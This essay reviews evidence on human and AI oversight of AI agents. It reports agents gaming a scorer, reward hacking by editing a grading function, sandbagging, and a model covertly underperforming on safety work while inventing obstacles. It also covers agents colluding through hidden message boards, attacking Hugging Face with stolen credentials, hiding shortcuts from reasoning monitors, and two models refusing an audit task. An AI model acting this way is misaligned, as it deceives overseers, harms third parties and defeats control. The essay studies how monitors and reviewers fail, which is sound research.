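In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that ask an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, which ExploitGym's developers had not intended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find clues about how the scorer worked.

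Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They also had the message board, which the agents had stored as 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files.

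Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 65 years of full-time work to read them all. Facebook's 15,000 reviewers could in theory have read them in a little over a working day, so length was only part of the difficulty. The agents wrote many of their messages as long strings of capitals and underscores, full of names they had invented. METR found that these messages, and the agents' reasoning, were hard to interpret without a lot of context.

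The investigators gave most of the reading to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 in free credits from the company. OpenAI raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At that speed, they could process the 65 years' worth of text in under seven minutes. METR says a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

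The AI helpers were poor investigators. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It could not rule out that its helpers had lied, since about 5% of the agents in the attack were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

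METR could check some things without reading everything. To find out whether it was missing transcripts, it picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough to estimate that share, but it would probably miss a single agent that had done something much worse than the others.

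METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledges that worry about discouraging them influenced some of its wording. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. Neither party had much reason to exaggerate how badly OpenAI's model did as an investigator.

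### AI auditors and their false alarms

METR's doubts about its helpers prompted a more systematic test. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) used transcripts of agents working on programming and research tasks, which METR had published in October 2025. Human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in them. Hall and Thompson gave the transcripts to five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels. Two more Claude models they tried refused the task.

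The auditors looked for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a high score, and sandbagging, in which it hides what it can do. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 discovered that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and edited the grading function so that every answer would pass. All the auditors caught this. With the threshold set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. But researchers had produced most of the sandbagging artificially, by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might be harder to catch.

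A false positive rate of 5% would be a serious burden for a large company. If it ran a million agent sessions a day and 1 in 1,000 involved sandbagging, an auditor with this accuracy would flag 800 real cases and 49,950 innocent ones. Fewer than 1 flag in 60 would be correct, and if people spent ten minutes on each, the company would need more than a thousand reviewers. It could pass the flags to a slower and more careful model first, as Anthropic does with its weapons filters, but nobody knows how many real cases the second model would dismiss.

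Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested cannot feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second claim holds best when misbehaviour is common. At a rate of 1 case in 1,000, nearly all flags are false, and a company that misjudged its auditor's false positive rate by a tenth of a percentage point could get an estimate more than twice the true figure. People would have to check a random sample of the flags to correct the estimate.

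OpenAI already uses AI to monitor its own coding agents. AI News reports that the monitoring system runs on GPT-5.4 and covers more than 99.9% of the agents' activity. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, each in less than 1% of traffic. OpenAI had seen no scheming or sabotage outside artificial tests. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as activity they had not reported.

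These figures measure how much the monitor reads, not how much misbehaviour it catches, just as Facebook's proactive rate was a poor measure of how much hate speech was still online. Employees mostly report what is easy to notice, so matching their reports is a weak test. The monitor found problems after they had happened, although OpenAI planned to have it block dangerous actions in advance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test rather than writing code for OpenAI's staff, so the incident doesn't prove that this monitor failed. But the message board ran for days, and researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May.

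The claim that AI systems produce too much output for people to review most resembles the earlier claim about social media posts. In both cases, software can read everything and pass a small share to people. But a moderator can read a post in seconds, while an AI transcript of 2 million tokens is longer than all seven Harry Potter novels, and the harmful step may be a single line. An AI monitor might also collude with the AI it checks, a risk Facebook did not face with its classifiers.

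### Reviewers who stop looking

A company can have a person approve each action before an agent takes it, known as having a human in the loop, instead of reading transcripts afterwards. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks this works badly. In an interview with The Register, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026), he said that people who have to approve an agent's actions repeatedly start well, then do an acceptable job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to hospital staff who jump at every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false ones. He would still use human approval, but sparingly.

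Amazon has a commercial interest in this view. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* notes that the company sells agents for programming and security, and an AI recruiter that interviews people with no human in the loop. These products are worth less if customers have to pay someone to watch them. Amazon does not always follow Brandwine's advice. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes to its software after a run of incidents. Amazon said only one of the incidents had directly involved AI tools. The two positions are compatible, because examining a few important changes is a very different job from clicking "approve" all day.

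*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further than Brandwine and calls it "impossible by construction" for a person to approve each action in a long task. That can't be literally true, because Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before each command by default, and its users gave it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests, so they may not have checked each one carefully.

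A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a programming session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve it. Anthropic's "auto mode", a classifier that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

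The testers got worse as they went on, as Brandwine would expect. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But they missed about 83% even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Brandwine thinks people start out doing a good job, but most of these testers never did. They may have been careless because the code was not theirs and nothing they cared about could break, or they may not have recognised the danger.

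Keeping the human check alongside the classifier would have added almost nothing, because the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Together, the two would have blocked 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic, like Amazon, profits when agents work longer without interruption. It does not give the classifier's false positive rate in this experiment, but one customer, the software company Gusto, found that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading.

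Some users had already stopped reviewing commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval requests, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. For these users, the realistic alternative to an imperfect classifier was often no check at all. Auto mode became the default for most of Claude Code's individual and small-team customers in August 2026. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

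Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* explains that each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so logs show when an agent acted on behalf of a particular employee, who remains responsible for what it did. Amazon also forbids some destructive actions and limits what each agent may touch. The limits can stop an outage. Accountability mainly settles who has to answer for one, which may make employees more careful about what they let agents do but doesn't help them notice when an agent goes wrong.

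### Blaming the design

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that human oversight of agents is failing, but they blame the way companies build the agents. Users have to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each step and foresee its consequences, all from a fast stream of dense text. The paper builds on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about what she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise agents.

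They also describe how inattention could make agents worse. Companies often train models on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends it to. Those summaries and plans will then make later reviewers even less attentive.

Their remedies include:

- asking reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation
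- grouping related actions so that a person reviews one finished piece of work instead of fifty commands
- planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them
- limiting long sessions, rotating reviewers, and having them regularly do the work without AI
- keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits if the work goes through

Anthropic's figures give some support to asking people for fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the whole plans the agent presented. People evidently look at the plans, though many may have rejected one because they wanted something different rather than because they spotted a danger.

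By planting errors, a company could at least measure how many its reviewers miss. A reviewer given 20 planted errors in a month would catch about three at the rate of Anthropic's testers, or 18 at a 90% rate. Airports have used this method for years by projecting images of weapons onto the X-ray screens of staff who check bags. Mitchell and colleagues concede that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the results.

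The evidence that AI does long-term damage to people's skills is weaker than the evidence that people stop paying attention within a session. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' accounts of their own experience and on early findings about people who write essays with AI. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents. Two of the three authors work for Hugging Face, an AI company, so they have no obvious reason to talk down the technology. Their paper proposes remedies, including systems designed to slow users down, but doesn't test them on people who oversee agents, and they admit that users may dislike such systems.

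The closest earlier case is the human review of social media posts, in which contractors spent seconds on each complaint and often got it wrong. But moderators mostly see posts that a person or software has already flagged as suspicious. Almost every agent action that a programmer reviews is harmless, which makes it much harder to stay alert. Programmers also have a reason to approve, because they want the agent to finish. And an agent can delete a database, which is harder to restore than a post.

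### Using debate to check answers

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time may not understand an AI's work. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot check unaided. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment, requested by someone who doesn't know enough to tell whether it is right. The usual answer is to get help from another AI, but that AI might also be wrong or dishonest.

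Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a judge. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a version in which each AI argues for one of two answers and a human judge chooses between them. Training rewards the AI that wins. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

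An arithmetic example shows how this could let a weak judge settle a hard question. Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,048,576 numbers, far more than the judge can add up. The AI defending its total has to give a subtotal for each half of the list. If the total is wrong but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must also be wrong, and the opponent picks that one. They keep splitting the disputed part in the same way. After 20 rounds, in which the judge has checked only 20 small additions, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

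This works because the opponent can always tell which half contains the error. In a less orderly subject, a dishonest AI could make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that its opponent knows is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton and colleagues, 2025), from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, lists three things that debate would still need: a solution to this problem, good human input, and a guarantee that the models have explored enough strategies in training.

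At a conference in August 2026, Irving, who co-wrote that paper, discussed the prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. According to a transcript by gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, they first took turns stating a belief while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. When Yudkowsky said he expected that aligning superhuman AI was beyond "current human institutions or their close neighbors", Irving held his hand high. Both have something at stake. Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation whose plans he came to defend, and Yudkowsky's reputation rests largely on his warnings.

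Much of the disagreement about debate is over whether the two AIs would oppose each other. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that playing AIs off against each other would stop working once they were intelligent enough to coordinate. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another and cooperated, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. But these agents were all trying to beat the same scorer. Debaters would each be trained to make the other lose, so if they cooperated, one of them would have to give up the reward.

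Experiments have given mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, with a tool that checked whether their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. In November 2026 Yudelson, Oza and colleagues tried debate on the more realistic problem of finding subtle sabotage in the code of AI safety research, which people are bad at spotting. They report in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate did little or no better than a single AI judge. Having many agents each look for one kind of sabotage did slightly better, but the gain was small enough to be chance.

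The judge had different kinds of evidence in the two tests. A quotation from a story is either genuine or not, just as the single number at the end of the arithmetic debate is either right or wrong. A judge would find it harder to get anything so definite from an argument about whether a strange choice in an experiment was sabotage, a mistake or a matter of taste. Yudelson and colleagues' project is small and still under way, so it is weak evidence against debate in general.

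Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AIs to solve the problem themselves, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano helped to invent debate and recently joined OpenAI's board, so he has more reason than most to sound optimistic.

### Whether AI can judge research

To help people oversee AI research, AIs need to be able to tell good ideas from bad ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models which proposal experts had judged better in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

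That is hardly better than chance. Guessing would score 60% or more on 92 pairs about 1 time in 25, and this was the best result of several models. Wang reran the test in November 2026 in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored below it. Models had become much better at programming and mathematics in the meantime, so this kind of judgement does not seem to improve automatically with other abilities.

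The task is also hard for people. They match the experts' labels only 77% of the time, so some of those labels are probably matters of opinion, and a model that disagrees with them is not always wrong. Still, a company choosing which safety research to pursue would currently do better to ask people than AI.

### Failures that monitors miss

A reviewer who understands the work can still be misled about how hard the AI tried. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks with different stated purposes. It completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was meant to make AI more capable, and about 10% when told it was for safety research. An earlier model,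 GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no difference.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, probably because so few of the failures came from reluctance. Out of 100 items described as safety research, the model would fail 90, but it would have failed about 84 of those under the other description too. A monitor would have to pick out the six or so failures caused by reluctance from the 84 caused by difficulty. Comparing results under the two descriptions worked much better because it did not require anyone to explain a particular failure.

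The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. This makes the model's motives look less sinister, but the overseer still received bad work and thought it was the model's best. GPT-6 Astra was also one of the auditors in Hall and Thompson's study, and anyone who relies on such a model to check other AIs would want to know whether it makes a full effort.

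Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty had largely worked. Google gives this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

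Both companies published findings that make their own models look less trustworthy, which is a reason to believe the findings. They also show that people can still discover this behaviour, at least when staff have noticed something odd or know that training went wrong. They don't show how much similar behaviour has gone unnoticed.

This claim is most like the one about libel on bulletin boards in the 1990s, which was also hard to judge from the text alone. But people who had been libelled usually knew it and complained, as Kenneth Zeran did, and courts could hear witnesses. A badly done experiment has no such victim to report it. A spammer eventually has to show the reader an advertisement, but an AI can do poor work without giving any such sign. Overseers do have one advantage over the courts, because they can give the same AI the same task a thousand times and change one detail.

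The claim that agents produce too much for anyone to check holds for people reading unaided but has failed for people using software. Auto mode checks every action and stopped most of the dangerous ones in Anthropic's test. The claim that people stop paying attention has held when they approve one command after another, but it is undecided for the redesigned kinds of review that Mitchell and colleagues propose. It is also undecided whether people can oversee AI when they can't judge its work or when it conceals its failures. Debate has worked when the judge could verify quotations but has not yet helped with realistic research. OpenAI found the hidden underperformance in GPT-6 Astra, although the company's monitors mostly missed it.
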